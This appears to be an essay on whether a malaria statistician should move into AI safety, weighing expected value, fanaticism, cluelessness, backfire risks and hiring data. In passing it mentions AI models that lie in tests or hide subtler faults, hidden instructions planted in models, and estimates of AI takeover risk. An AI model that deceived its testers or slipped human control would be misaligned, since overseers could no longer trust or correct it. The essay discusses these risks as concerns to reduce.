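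One of Monton's arguments may still bother her. Maximising expected value works well over a long run of independent gambles because the wins eventually outweigh the losses, but a person lives only once and won't face enough gambles for that. Wilkinson replies that morality is about how the whole world goes, and that across countless people making such choices, even very unlikely gambles are worthwhile overall. This reply is weaker for AI risk than for most causes. The 2,000 people in the field are all betting on one event, so their bets aren't independent, and even together they have a 99% chance of making no difference to it. A long run of independent gambles would have to include the work of people on pandemics, nuclear war and many other dangers.

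Ordinary caution also involves small probabilities. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, found that views that rule out mainstream work for the long-term future also tend to rule out seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* has a good reply. Wearing a seatbelt is sensible, but it doesn't follow that any sacrifice is justified for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit. Putting on a seatbelt takes a couple of seconds, while the statistician would be giving up 30 lives. Kokotajlo himself thought it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of success.

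A more practical objection is that nobody knows the probability. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that our evidence is usually too coarse to determine the probability of a very unlikely outcome, and that this sometimes justifies rounding it down to zero. The statistician got one in 20 million by dividing a guess by 2,000 and then by 100. She can't tell from her evidence whether the true figure is one in 20 million or one in a billion, which is on the other side of her break-even point. But if everyone rounds down, Parfit's problem returns. It would be better to start with the whole field's chance of reducing the risk, which is larger, and then estimate what she adds.

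There may be no single right answer. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can consistently satisfy all our intuitions against long shots. He doesn't conclude that everyone must be a fanatic, and favours a middle position in which a person may leave some sure goods and long shots unranked. On that view, the statistician could reasonably choose either option.

### Wanting to be the one who makes the difference

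People's reluctance to take a long shot often has little to do with any theory of probability. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor called Evie who has $1,000 to give. She is convinced that reducing extinction risk does more good in expectation, but she is drawn to global health because she knows her $1,000 will almost certainly achieve next to nothing against extinction. People in her position often say they are averse to risk.

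Greaves and colleagues point out that this has to be a particular kind of risk aversion, in which Evie wants to avoid the possibility that *she* makes no difference. If she were worried instead about how badly things might go for the world, extinction would be one of her greatest fears, and she might have even more reason to work against it.

They use a coin toss to show what is wrong with this. If you do nothing, the world gets 10 units of good on heads and none on tails. You have two ways to help:

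- Option A adds 10 units whichever way the coin lands, so the world ends up with 20 on heads or 10 on tails.
- Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so the world ends up with 10 on heads or 21 on tails.

Either option gives the world a 50% chance of getting 10. Otherwise the world gets 20 under A and 21 under B, so B is better for the world. But you are certain to make a difference under A, whereas under B there is a 50% chance that you make none. If you choose A for that reason, you accept a worse prospect for everyone else so that you can be sure of having helped. Work on AI risk is like B in that it makes a difference only if things would otherwise go badly.

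The same preference can lead a group to a worse outcome. Suppose Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that if both people choose them, exactly one succeeds, so together they are certain to save four lives with no harm. But if both people want to be sure that they personally save someone, they both choose the safe project, which saves the same four lives in total but also does the harm. A research field can make the same mistake if everyone avoids approaches that will each probably fail, even though one of them is likely to work.

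Greaves and colleagues suspect that people who care about others often have such preferences because they want a meaningful life. Somebody whose donations save hundreds of children has done something significant, while somebody whose work on extinction turns out to make no difference may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. The four philosophers understand the wish, but they doubt that it makes sense for a person whose idea of a meaningful life is to be benevolent. If benevolence means wanting the world to be better, it isn't benevolent to choose a worse prospect for the world in order to have helped.

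I think this is right, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Evie already accepts that extinction work has the higher expected value. The statistician doesn't, and if she stays in malaria research because she thinks the 400 is inflated, she isn't putting her own role ahead of the world's good. The same goes for somebody who believes that compassion or justice gives a sick child a stronger claim, which the four philosophers recognise as a separate reason. They also don't claim that wanting to make a difference is always immoral. That desire may also affect how hard the statistician works, and so how much she contributes.

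She could test herself by imagining that a colleague would take over her malaria work and save as many children. If she would still mind leaving, some of her reluctance comes from wanting to be the person who saves them.

### One in ten is an ordinary risk

The statistician's one chance in 20 million is the product of two very different chances. She has a 10% chance of getting a role in which she would do better than the next candidate and, if she gets it, a one in two million chance of averting extinction.

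Nobody in the dispute over fanaticism suggests ignoring a 10% chance. Researchers apply for grants at similar odds, and Monton's cut-off is far lower. She can also learn a good deal about this chance by applying, although she may never find out how good the next candidate was. The sceptical case against unproven causes only gives her a reason to check the 10% figure, which is also a guess. A 90% chance of failure may still matter a great deal to her own life if she has a mortgage or would have to leave a secure job. Wilkinson accepts that Monton's point about living only once has some force for decisions about one's own welfare. Applying before she resigns would remove much of this personal risk.

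The objections to tiny probabilities all concern the one-in-two-million chance, and so does Evie's fear of never having made a difference. Applying for jobs won't settle these worries, and if she finds them convincing, even a guaranteed role might not persuade her to move.

She can avoid some of this dispute by counting smaller disasters as well as extinction. Suppose that, once in a useful role, she had one chance in 1,000 of preventing an AI accident that would kill a million people. That would avert 1,000 expected deaths, or 100 after allowing for her 10% chance of getting the role, which is still more than 30. These figures are also invented, but a one-in-1,000 chance is much easier to take seriously. She could also ask people in the field which accidents they have in mind and how one more statistician would help prevent them.

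## What if AI safety work does nothing, or does harm?

The statistician's estimate of 400 averted deaths assumed that her work would reduce the risk if she got a useful role. But her work could fail without anybody noticing, or it could make a catastrophe more likely.

### Failing without finding out

If the statistician tests a malaria vaccine that doesn't work, she finds out because children in the vaccinated villages catch malaria as often as children elsewhere, and the project ends.

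AI safety work rarely gives such clear results. Suppose she invents a better way to estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research. Several companies use it, other researchers cite it, and a funder pays for a second version, but it never changes a decision by any company or government. Her work would have all the usual signs of success without affecting the risk. Some people in the field call this *hidden failure*.

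A safety project needs people to adopt it, and it then has to reduce the danger. It is easy to see that a project has no users, but much harder to see whether a popular one reduces the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The project may address a problem that has little to do with catastrophe, its solution may not work, or the team may carry out a good plan badly. In each case, it can have as many users and citations as a project that works.

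Hidden failure alone needn't change her choice. Even if her work in a useful role had a 90% chance of achieving nothing, it would avert an expected 40 deaths instead of 400, compared with 30 from malaria research. However likely hidden failure is, it can't make the total negative.

### What if the work makes things worse?

*Sign uncertainty* means not knowing whether an action makes things better or worse on balance. Suppose the statistician's work helps with probability *p* and otherwise does an equal amount of harm. The expected number of deaths averted is then:

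$$400p - 400(1-p) = 400(2p-1)$$

If *p* is 51%, the 400 shrinks to 8, and she should stay where she is. She breaks even at about 54%.

The harm needn't be the same size as the benefit, and her break-even point depends heavily on how large it is:

| Size of the harm, compared with the benefit | Chance of helping at which AI work matches malaria work |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 38% |
| Equal | 54% |
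| Twice as large | 69% |

Counting future generations changes the answer again. If success would avert 4,500 expected deaths instead of 400, a 51% chance of helping is worth 90 expected deaths averted, and she breaks even at 50.3%. So the more people she counts, the less her chance of helping needs to exceed 50%. Unfortunately, it is also harder to be confident that it exceeds 50% when the effects stretch over centuries.

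### Do the experts think it's a coin toss?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has put the odds that his actions make things better at barely above even. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested odds of 51 to 49. Karnofsky replied that he thought they were worse than that, more like "50+ε%". A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum paraphrased this as a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse.

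The paraphrase is roughly fair, but it omits that Karnofsky was talking about effects on the whole future of humanity, over billions of years. When Wiblin suggested 60/40 for effects over the next few decades, Karnofsky said that such odds become more reasonable as the aim gets narrower. Wiblin's 60/40 also applied only to work that has an effect, and he thought almost all of it would turn out not to matter. Karnofsky still considers AI probably the most important thing to work on, though not by orders of magnitude, because it is so uncertain whether the work will help or do harm.

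The statistician's 400 includes only people alive today, so 60/40 may be closer to the figure she needs. At 60/40, her AI work would be worth 80 averted deaths. But 60/40 and 51/49 are both impressions from a conversation, and her decision depends on which is closer to the truth.

Wiblin also found it hard to believe that doubling every safety project would have only a 51% chance of helping. Karnofsky agreed that the odds for the whole field are better, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. If 2,000 people each had an independent 51% chance of helping, and every contribution were the same size, they would have roughly an 80% chance of doing more good than harm overall. The statistician's own expected contribution is still 8, though. The mistakes also may not be independent. If safety research as a whole makes AI arrive sooner, adding more researchers won't cancel that out.

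A second example is Jesse Clifton, who stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2025. The center works to reduce "s-risks" (risks of suffering on an enormous scale). In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), he explains that he had become increasingly convinced that we are clueless about whether work against s-risks reduces or increases expected suffering. He thought it plausible that the same is true of attempts to improve expected total welfare in general.

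His departure is weaker evidence against AI safety than it may sound, because his firm conclusion was only about s-risks. He moved part-time to another funder to lead its animal welfare grantmaking and help with its AI grants, and he wasn't confident that animal welfare avoids the problem. The center's other conceptual researchers had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) describes plans to continue the work in 2026.

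### How safety work can backfire

The most familiar worry is that safety research makes AI more capable. *What just happened?*, by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, tells the history of one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers worried about alignment did much of the early work on it. RLHF made models far more useful. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of one more than 100 times its size.

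Some of the same concerns motivated WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. One argument for treating it as alignment work was that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. According to the history, ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code and its question-and-answer format, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, defends the work by arguing that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. He also argues that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making progress more abrupt when they caught on. *What just happened?* rejects both arguments and points out that reasoning like the second can justify speeding up almost anything, but its author isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world.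 We can't tell how much difference RLHF made, because nobody can rerun the past decade without it. The history does show that a researcher's motive for developing a technique has little influence on what a company later does with it.

Warnings can have a similar effect, because telling people that a technology could transform the world may persuade some of them to build it. Schmied (2026) notes in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* adds that Open Philanthropy gave millions of dollars to OpenAI in its early days, which may have increased the risk Open Philanthropy hoped to reduce.

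Safety work can also give a company credibility it hasn't earned. A company with a respected safety team can reassure regulators and recruits even if the team has no power to delay a product. This is usually called safety-washing. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Schmied's list, considers it the most significant of the dangers and accuses Anthropic of recruiting naive young effective altruists for work that is little more than corporate virtue-signalling. He offers no evidence in that comment, but an outsider would find it hard to confirm or refute the accusation.

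Even research that works might do harm. Suppose a company delays releasing a model because the model tells obvious lies in tests. Researchers fix the lying and the company releases the model, which has a subtler and more dangerous fault that nobody has noticed. A passage collected in *Quotes* argues that working on highly visible safety problems may have negative expected value, because it brings release forward and leaves less time to work on less visible ones.

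*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* describes a different route to harm. Without regulation, cautious companies adopt new safety methods and slow down, while reckless companies ignore them and take the lead. This depends on the methods being expensive. Karnofsky thinks companies can often get large safety benefits at very little cost, and that competitors will then copy them. He may be right about some methods and wrong about others. He also has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, one of its founders.

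Some work reduces one danger but increases another. A method that makes AI reliably obey its owners would also help a small group use AI to seize power. Limiting advanced AI to a few closely watched projects would make it easier to prevent an accident, but would concentrate power in those projects. Karnofsky thinks that most AI policies push towards either more or less concentration of power, and so have close to a 50% chance of doing harm.

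Schmied guesses there is about a 60% chance that AI safety has done more good than harm so far, though he says he has no properly considered view. Listing possible harms doesn't establish how likely they are, and someone could write an equally long list of ways safety work helps. But several of the harms on this list may already have happened, so it would be a mistake to treat harm as a remote possibility.

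### Must you be certain that you'll help?

One person who joined an effective altruism organisation straight from college has described leaving the movement at 26, in the month that FTX collapsed. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors. An arms race between OpenAI and Anthropic was beginning around then, and it seemed to this person and others that investing in AI safety had mainly made AI more capable. The person felt guilty about quitting for years, until a friend suggested that the best thing to do about AI risk might be to stop working on AI. They now don't want to try for a big impact unless they are certain it would be good.

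This is one person's view, burnout and disillusionment also contributed to the decision, and the job wasn't in AI research. But the account illustrates a real danger. Sincere people can gain influence, work hard and later be horrified by what they helped bring about.

Certainty is still too strict a standard. Even bed nets would fail it, since some people use them for fishing and pollute the water. One reader suggested a better approach, which is to cultivate the skill of not deceiving yourself. Somebody who wants to believe her work matters can usually find an argument that it does, and if the results won't be visible for ten years, she won't find out before then if she is wrong. AI companies also pay well and employ many of the people she would ask for an opinion. She should therefore be more suspicious of a clever argument for work that speeds up AI than of an equally clever one for a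 small project whose results she could check within a year.

### When there is no probability to use

The arithmetic so far is based on a definite chance that the statistician will help, such as 51%. A deeper worry is that she may have no good reason to choose any particular number.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), starts from the observation that nearly everything we do has enormous consequences we can't foresee. Helping an old lady across the road slightly changes when other people arrive where they are going, and before long it changes which children they conceive. One of their descendants might become a murderous dictator. These later effects don't fade, and they are very unlikely to cancel out.

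This case needn't trouble anybody, because not helping the old lady could produce a dictator just as easily. For every story about how helping ends in disaster, there is an equally plausible one about how not helping does. The two stories deserve equal probability, so the unforeseeable effects make no difference to the expected value of helping. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*.

In *complex cluelessness*, we have particular reasons to think that one option will have systematically better long-run effects, different reasons to think the same of the other option, and no clear way to weigh them. Protecting AI models against sabotage is an example. It could stop a hostile government or a misaligned AI from planting hidden instructions in a model that millions of people rely on. But Wiblin mentions an argument that fear of sabotage might discourage the United States and China from racing.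 If so, better protection could make a race more likely. Karnofsky replies that frightened governments might race anyway. These arguments are too different to cancel out, so it would be arbitrary to call the odds 50/50.

Greaves explores the idea that somebody in this position should use a range of probabilities. Suppose the statistician can only put her chance of helping somewhere between 45% and 60%. The expected effect of her AI work then ranges from 40 extra deaths to 80 deaths averted. Malaria work, at 30 deaths averted, falls inside that range, so AI work is better under some of the probabilities she considers reasonable and malaria work is better under others.

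What the statistician ought to do then depends on the rule she adopts. A permissive rule allows any option unless an alternative is better under every probability in the range, so she may choose either job. A strict rule forbids an option if an alternative is better under any of them, so both jobs are wrong. Greaves finds a third rule more promising as an explanation of why such choices feel uncomfortable. Under that rule, there is no fact about whether either job is permissible, but she still has to pick one.

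*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* recommends spreading effort over several causes because the value of AI safety is so unclear. A commenter objected that this makes sense if the chance of helping is barely above 50%, but not if we are clueless, because then we have no more reason to support a cause than its exact opposite. The post's author accepted the distinction, admitted to feeling clueless, and leaned towards work with shorter chains of cause and effect.

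*Reducing x-risk might be actively harmful* questions the goal itself, because if humanity survives, it may spread factory farming or other suffering across space. How much this matters depends on how a person weighs suffering against happiness, and on whether she expects future people to treat animals and other minds better than we do. It has less bearing on the statistician's figure of 400, which counts only the deaths of people alive today.

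Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Greaves herself ends by doubting that it is so serious. Choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children also involves conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh, yet most people make these choices without being paralysed. Perhaps they are right to, and would-be altruists should be equally relaxed. That attitude is sensible, but only after you have looked into the decision.

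### Finding out which way it points

The statistician can look for a project with better odds of doing good than the field as a whole. She can ask who would use the result, which decision it might change, and what the least responsible company could do with it. A method for checking companies' safety claims probably has better odds than one that also helps them train stronger models.

Better information can be very valuable even if it is unreliable. Suppose she starts with a 51% chance of helping and investigates a project before she commits to it. Her investigation gives the right answer only 60% of the time, whether the project is good or bad. If the answer is favourable, her chance of helping rises to about 61%, and she takes the job. Otherwise she stays in malaria research. On average, this plan averts about 59 deaths, compared with 30 if she doesn't investigate. Spending three months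 on the investigation would reduce the 59 by about 2.5.

This works only if the evidence is good enough to change her mind. If it is less than about 53% accurate, malaria would still come out ahead even after a favourable answer, so there would be no point in asking. That accuracy may be unachievable for the very long-run effects that worry Karnofsky and Clifton, but it seems easily achievable for questions such as whether a regulator would use her estimates.

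### Is malaria work any clearer?

Defenders of AI safety can reply that the same doubts apply to malaria work. Bed nets are Greaves's main example of complex cluelessness. Saving a child's life affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. The total effect on everyone else could be much larger than the benefit to the child. Foreign funding for health services might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. Karnofsky agrees that if you judge bed nets by their effects on all future generations, the odds that they do good are very close to 50/50.

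This is a good reply to anyone who chooses between AI and malaria work by counting effects over the whole future. If the statistician rejects AI work because its effects over the next million years are unclear, she can't call malaria work safe by looking only at the next 60 years. Over a million years, she is clueless about the effects of both jobs, and neither the 30 nor the 400 is much use to her.

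This reply is much weaker if she cares mainly about people alive today. The doubts about bed nets mostly concern side effects, and a child saved by a net is still alive whatever happens to the population. The doubts about AI safety work are about whether it achieves its immediate purpose. If her work speeds up a dangerous model or gives a company false confidence, it could help kill the people she was trying to protect, perhaps within a few years. People in global health also broadly agree that fewer children should die of preventable diseases, whereas almost anything she did in AI would be the opposite of what some other group worried about AI was trying to do.

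So the reply removes malaria work's advantage in the very long run, where nobody can predict much, but not over the next few decades. That nearer-term advantage is real, and she would need a particular AI project with clearly better odds than 51/49 to outweigh it.

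## Is the path missing, or only hard to see?

The statistician still hasn't found an AI project that seems clearly more likely to help than to harm. There may be no such project for her, or she may not have looked properly. Rodriguez thinks that many people who take the risk seriously could find useful work if they tried. In an appeal published on 30 November 2026, she asked followers of 80,000 Hours to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas.

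### The case for switching now

Rodriguez is speaking to people who already believe that superintelligence may be only a year or two away, including people who save children's lives for a living. She used to answer "Yeah, maybe" when they asked whether to switch to AI safety, but she no longer hedges. Her argument is roughly this:

1. AI companies could pass a point of no return in the next 12 to 18 months, so 2027 may be the last year in which most people can make a difference.
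2. Effort can still help. California now makes the largest AI companies report how they manage certain risks, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let in independent evaluators, and Congress has several proposals for slowing AI down.
3. Most of the work is badly understaffed, and funders have money waiting for good projects.
4. People can go back to other causes if humanity gets through this.
5. So anyone who might be able to work on AI safety should try now.

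She is certain that she would struggle with the rejections, and some of her lowest points in her twenties came while she was applying for jobs in effective altruism. Her colleagues who advise career changers say that people drop out fairly often once they see how much work it takes.

Forecasters disagree about whether there is so little time, but the appeal still holds if there is more, since the statistician could then train first. Her position is harder if Rodriguez is right. Short timelines make each month of delay matter more, but they also favour people who are already useful, because an organisation with 12 months left has little reason to spend six of them teaching a beginner.

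The recent successes show that the field as a whole can get something done, but not what one more person would add. A duty to report risks also falls short of a duty to reduce them. The statistician could go back to malaria in 2029, but that would be too late for the children who died in the meantime.

That leaves the claim about understaffing, which she can check.

### How hard is it to get in?

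Employers are certainly hiring. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers the AI safety and security roles listed on the 80,000 Hours job board in the three years to March 2026, about 100 a month. Employers also seem to have trouble finding people. When 80,000 Hours runs a search for an employer, roughly half the people hired were never in its candidate database.

Getting in is another matter. The best-known entrance is probably MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022. By summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, it accepted 4.3% of those who entered the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the summer 2026 applicants through the process:

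| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Language models did the first screening and graded the applications in the second round, so 1,399 people were eliminated before any mentor considered them. MATS made offers to a smaller share of those who chose its policy and strategy track (3.8%) than of those who chose its empirical track (6.4%), though many people chose more than one track.

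It isn't clear that the odds are still getting worse. The 2025 and 2026 rates are based on different ways of counting applicants, and MATS has grown. One commenter on *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship* guesses that acceptance rates across the field have barely changed in two years, because programmes have added places as fast as they gained applicants. But MATS's applicant pool is much larger than it was. Its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* puts completed applications at 878 three cohorts earlier, about two-fifths of the 2026 number.

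The statistician had given herself a 10% chance of getting a role in which she would do better than the next candidate. That is too high for a single application to a fellowship like MATS. If she made five applications with a 5.7% chance each, and the results were independent, she would have about a 25% chance of at least one offer. But the results wouldn't be independent, because whatever led one programme to reject her would probably lead the others to reject her too.

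An offer also isn't enough, because she has to be better than whoever would otherwise have taken the place. MATS's own data give some reason to doubt that an offer shows this. In three cohorts, everything in the applications together explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in how mentors later rated the fellows (MATS, 2026). Scores on a timed coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did.

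Those results cover only people whom MATS had already admitted, so they can't show that the selection is worthless. Similarly, height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players score most, but it strongly affects who turns professional. The results do suggest that MATS can't reliably tell its last few fellows from the 63 people on its waiting list. If so, a fellow who only just gets in is highly replaceable. Rejection is also weak evidence that someone who only just missed would have done badly, which should comfort them.

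Finding a job after a fellowship may be harder. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of writing on hiring published up to April 2026, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. On 17 June, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 advertised jobs at eight AI safety organisations, excluding the leading AI companies. Only about four of these jobs (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. Eight organisations are a small sample, and many jobs are never publicly advertised. MATS, a prestigious programme, says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field, but many of them entered when there were far fewer competitors.

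### Too many applicants and too few people

A February 2026 discussion, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, was about why strong candidates struggle to find roles in a field described as desperate for staff. One participant argued that if the problem were really neglected and urgent, hiring would look like the technology industry's during the Covid pandemic, with fast growth and more willingness to train capable people. Another saw a mismatch between telling people that the world needs them to work on AI and having jobs for fewer than half of the good people who want to.

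The best explanation is a lack of supervisors. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and reported the results in *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the work drops. Organisations that lack time for training hire only people who need little supervision.

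Suppose an organisation has four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, giving it 12 junior places. If 600 people apply, it turns away 588, even if 100 of the applicants would have done well with guidance. A donor could double the salary budget without creating any more junior places, since nobody would be free to supervise the new hires, but one more senior researcher would create three.

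So Rodriguez is probably right that organisations can't find the right people, and the applicants who say there are no jobs are probably right too. There may well be money waiting, as she says, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers worldwide, too few for the field's needs. Rodriguez also says that every person who takes the problem seriously makes a good outcome more likely. That is doubtful for the 2,204th applicant to MATS, whose application mostly affects who gets a place and hardly affects how many places there are.

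Organisations with little time to supervise also can't risk a bad hire, so they rely on people they know rather than strangers they're unsure about. Teichman found that having worked directly with a candidate, or hearing praise from a trusted colleague, counts for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. An outsider may be as good as the person hired but have nobody to vouch for her.

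The statistician already works without supervision in malaria research and catches other people's mistakes, which is the sort of independence these employers want. She lacks knowledge of AI safety and a reference from anyone in the field. This gap is smaller than a new graduate's, but it isn't trivial. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* reports on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, technology and policy. They described getting into AI safety as the most complicated career move they had ever made.

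### Work that needs no research background

Most fellowships train researchers, so judging the field by its fellowships gives a distorted idea of what it needs. 80,000 Hours suggests looking for the AI safety version of the job you already have. A journalist or marketer could explain the risks to people outside the field, since insiders wrote most of the existing material for each other. Someone who has run events or a business could make sure an organisation hires on time and pays its staff. Experience in government can be useful even if it had nothing to do with AI.

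Some of these roles are among the hardest to fill. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organisations can hire from outside for operations work such as finance and law, but work such as running a training programme usually requires knowledge of the field. Senior operations staff are especially scarce. Employers want people who are both experienced and committed to reducing the risk, but mostly find people who are only one or the other. A good head of operations can let an organisation take on several more researchers, so hiring one may do more than hiring another researcher.

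However, these jobs are also hard to get. A generalist vacancy can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's requirements. There are few fellowships for generalists, so they are most likely to get in through personal connections. Government jobs may require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, a law or policy degree, or a move to Washington or Brussels.

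Research management may be the most promising suggestion for the statistician. It means helping researchers plan their work, notice problems and finish projects. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists research managers among the hardest people to find and notes that they needn't be great researchers. Grantmaking is another possibility, since she has spent years distinguishing promising results from noise.

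### Is research even the bottleneck?

Some people who work on AI policy argued in 2026 that the field has enough research for now and lacks political will, because AI companies aren't using many of the precautions already available. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has talked of a list of 40 things, none especially hard, that would deal with much of the problem if companies did them. On this view, companies competing with each other won't do them voluntarily, so governments have to insist, and most officials have barely thought about the danger. Talking to a minister's adviser would therefore do more good than writing another research paper.

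Very few people have those conversations. By one count, American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, roughly 7% dealt with loss of control over AI and fewer than 1% explicitly dealt with existential risk. One campaigner in Canada, working alone for the organization ControlAI, assembled a cross-party group of MPs and prompted parliamentary hearings on superintelligence.

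The potential gain is large if the estimates are at all reliable. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, tentatively put the risk of AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries no harder to prevent it than it does now, and 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. He later decided that the improvement would be significantly smaller, and a revised figure for the risk under an agreement is about 19%. Neither estimate shows how much one more advocate raises the chance of an agreement.

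There are good reasons for caution. One person making this case heads a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and openly asks readers to discount for that. The Canadian campaign is a success picked from an unknown number of attempts, and hearings are still a long way from a law. Persuasion is also slow. In one well-regarded study, ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of opinion to the 53rd. Advocates can also make an issue partisan or lock in bad rules, and warnings about powerful AI have helped inspire new AI companies before. Nobody in this debate claims that the known precautions would control a superintelligence, but advocates reply that companies would have to adopt them before anyone could find out where they fail.

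The argument is stronger if most additional technical work changes little, which is plausible, though nobody has measured it. Suppose 20% of researchers produce 80% of the important advances, and the same split applies again within that 20%. Then 4% of researchers produce 64% of the advances, and the other 96% produce an average of 0.375 of an equal share each. That is more than the tenth of a share that the statistician assumed for herself, but it is only an average, and many of the 96% may contribute almost nothing.

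Still, research can also support persuasion. Advocates use it when they talk to officials, especially experiments in which AI models behave dangerously in ways anyone can recognise. If the statistician could give a more trustworthy estimate of how quickly AI is speeding up its own development, an advocate might use it the following week, though she would have to ask some advocates whether they want one.

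### What is a beginner worth when AI does the research?

Much of a junior researcher's job has been writing code, running experiments on other people's ideas and reporting the results. AI systems increasingly do this work. METR says they are already speeding up research at Anthropic, and safety research uses many of the same skills.

In principle this could help newcomers. The statistician is a poor machine-learning engineer, and an AI system that writes code would remove one of her main handicaps. But it would also write code for every other applicant, and for the senior researchers who might otherwise have needed an assistant.

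MATS found that experienced people benefit more from AI coding tools. Senior engineers notice and correct bad design in AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and end up with code that somebody has to rewrite. The organisations interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years and to place more value on research taste, meaning the ability to pick a promising question, keep it to a manageable size and decide what to do next without constant guidance. They still wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an established agenda, but a majority of the technical organisations thought that people who open up new lines of research would become more valuable within two years.

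These impressions come from 23 interviews and date from late 2025, and the pace of change since then suggests that the estimate of two to five years may be too long. If so, a person who spends a year learning to run standard experiments might finish just as employers stop needing that skill. Learning to check experiments would be safer. When AI systems run ten times as many experiments, they also produce ten times as many results that might be noise or have a hidden flaw, and somebody has to decide which to believe. The statistician already does this for vaccines, but it is uncertain whether she could do it for AI experiments, and AI systems may soon do much of the checking as well.

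Automation also weakens one common reason for joining an AI company, which is to influence it from the inside. Rodriguez tells people who already work at one that how they use their voice may matter more than anything else they do there, but only until AI can do their jobs. A newcomer would have even less time to gain influence.

### Critch's advice to juniors

People in the field used to advise beginners to take a much slower route. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch recommended that junior researchers get into a good graduate programme in AI and concentrate on whatever would help them personally to understand safety, without worrying yet about contributing. He advised them to turn to the social impact of their work only once they had learned enough to produce something useful to others.

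Critch was worried about self-deception. He had met environmentalists who said they were working on climate change but were studying the roots of an arbitrary species of tree, and who could only vaguely explain how that would help. He feared that AI companies would fill up with people who cared about safety but did nothing relevant to it, creating a false sense of security. Letting students call their work learning removed the pressure to pretend that it was already helping.

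One reader objected that someone who spends years absorbing other people's ideas gets no practice at producing her own, and may discover only late that she is bad at it. Teichman's interviews support the objection, since employers say they can't find independent people. A doctorate also makes little sense with a deadline of 12 to 18 months. But Critch is right to be honest that learning is different from contributing. The statistician would mostly be learning for her first few months, and she shouldn't count that as reducing the risk.

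### A three-month test

The statistician can find out more by trying than by reading further arguments about whether to try. If she keeps her job and spends eight hours a week on the search for 13 weeks, she has 104 hours. The plan below is an illustration:

| Weeks | Hours | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 24 | Takes a short course and talks to five people in different kinds of job |
| 4–9 | 48 | Completes one small project and sends it to people who might use it |
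| 10–13 | 32 | Applies for one fellowship and one or two jobs, including one outside research |

For the course, she could take one run by BlueDot, a training organisation. When 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations how newcomers should build skills, the leaders mentioned BlueDot's courses most often (*Survey results*, 2025). In the conversations, she should ask about particular decisions that a statistician could help with, because people may answer yes to "Could I be useful?" just to be polite.

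The project matters most. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers want people who can lead work independently, and that a few impressive projects can show this as well as years of experience. Rodriguez describes how her colleague Luca noticed that people struggled to find AI safety jobs and built a platform to match them with roles. Someone who had seen it recommended him to 80,000 Hours, which hired him. Plenty of people must have built things that nobody noticed, so his story doesn't show that this usually works. The statistician might take a published estimate of AI progress, test how much it changes under different reasonable assumptions, and write up the results in five pages.

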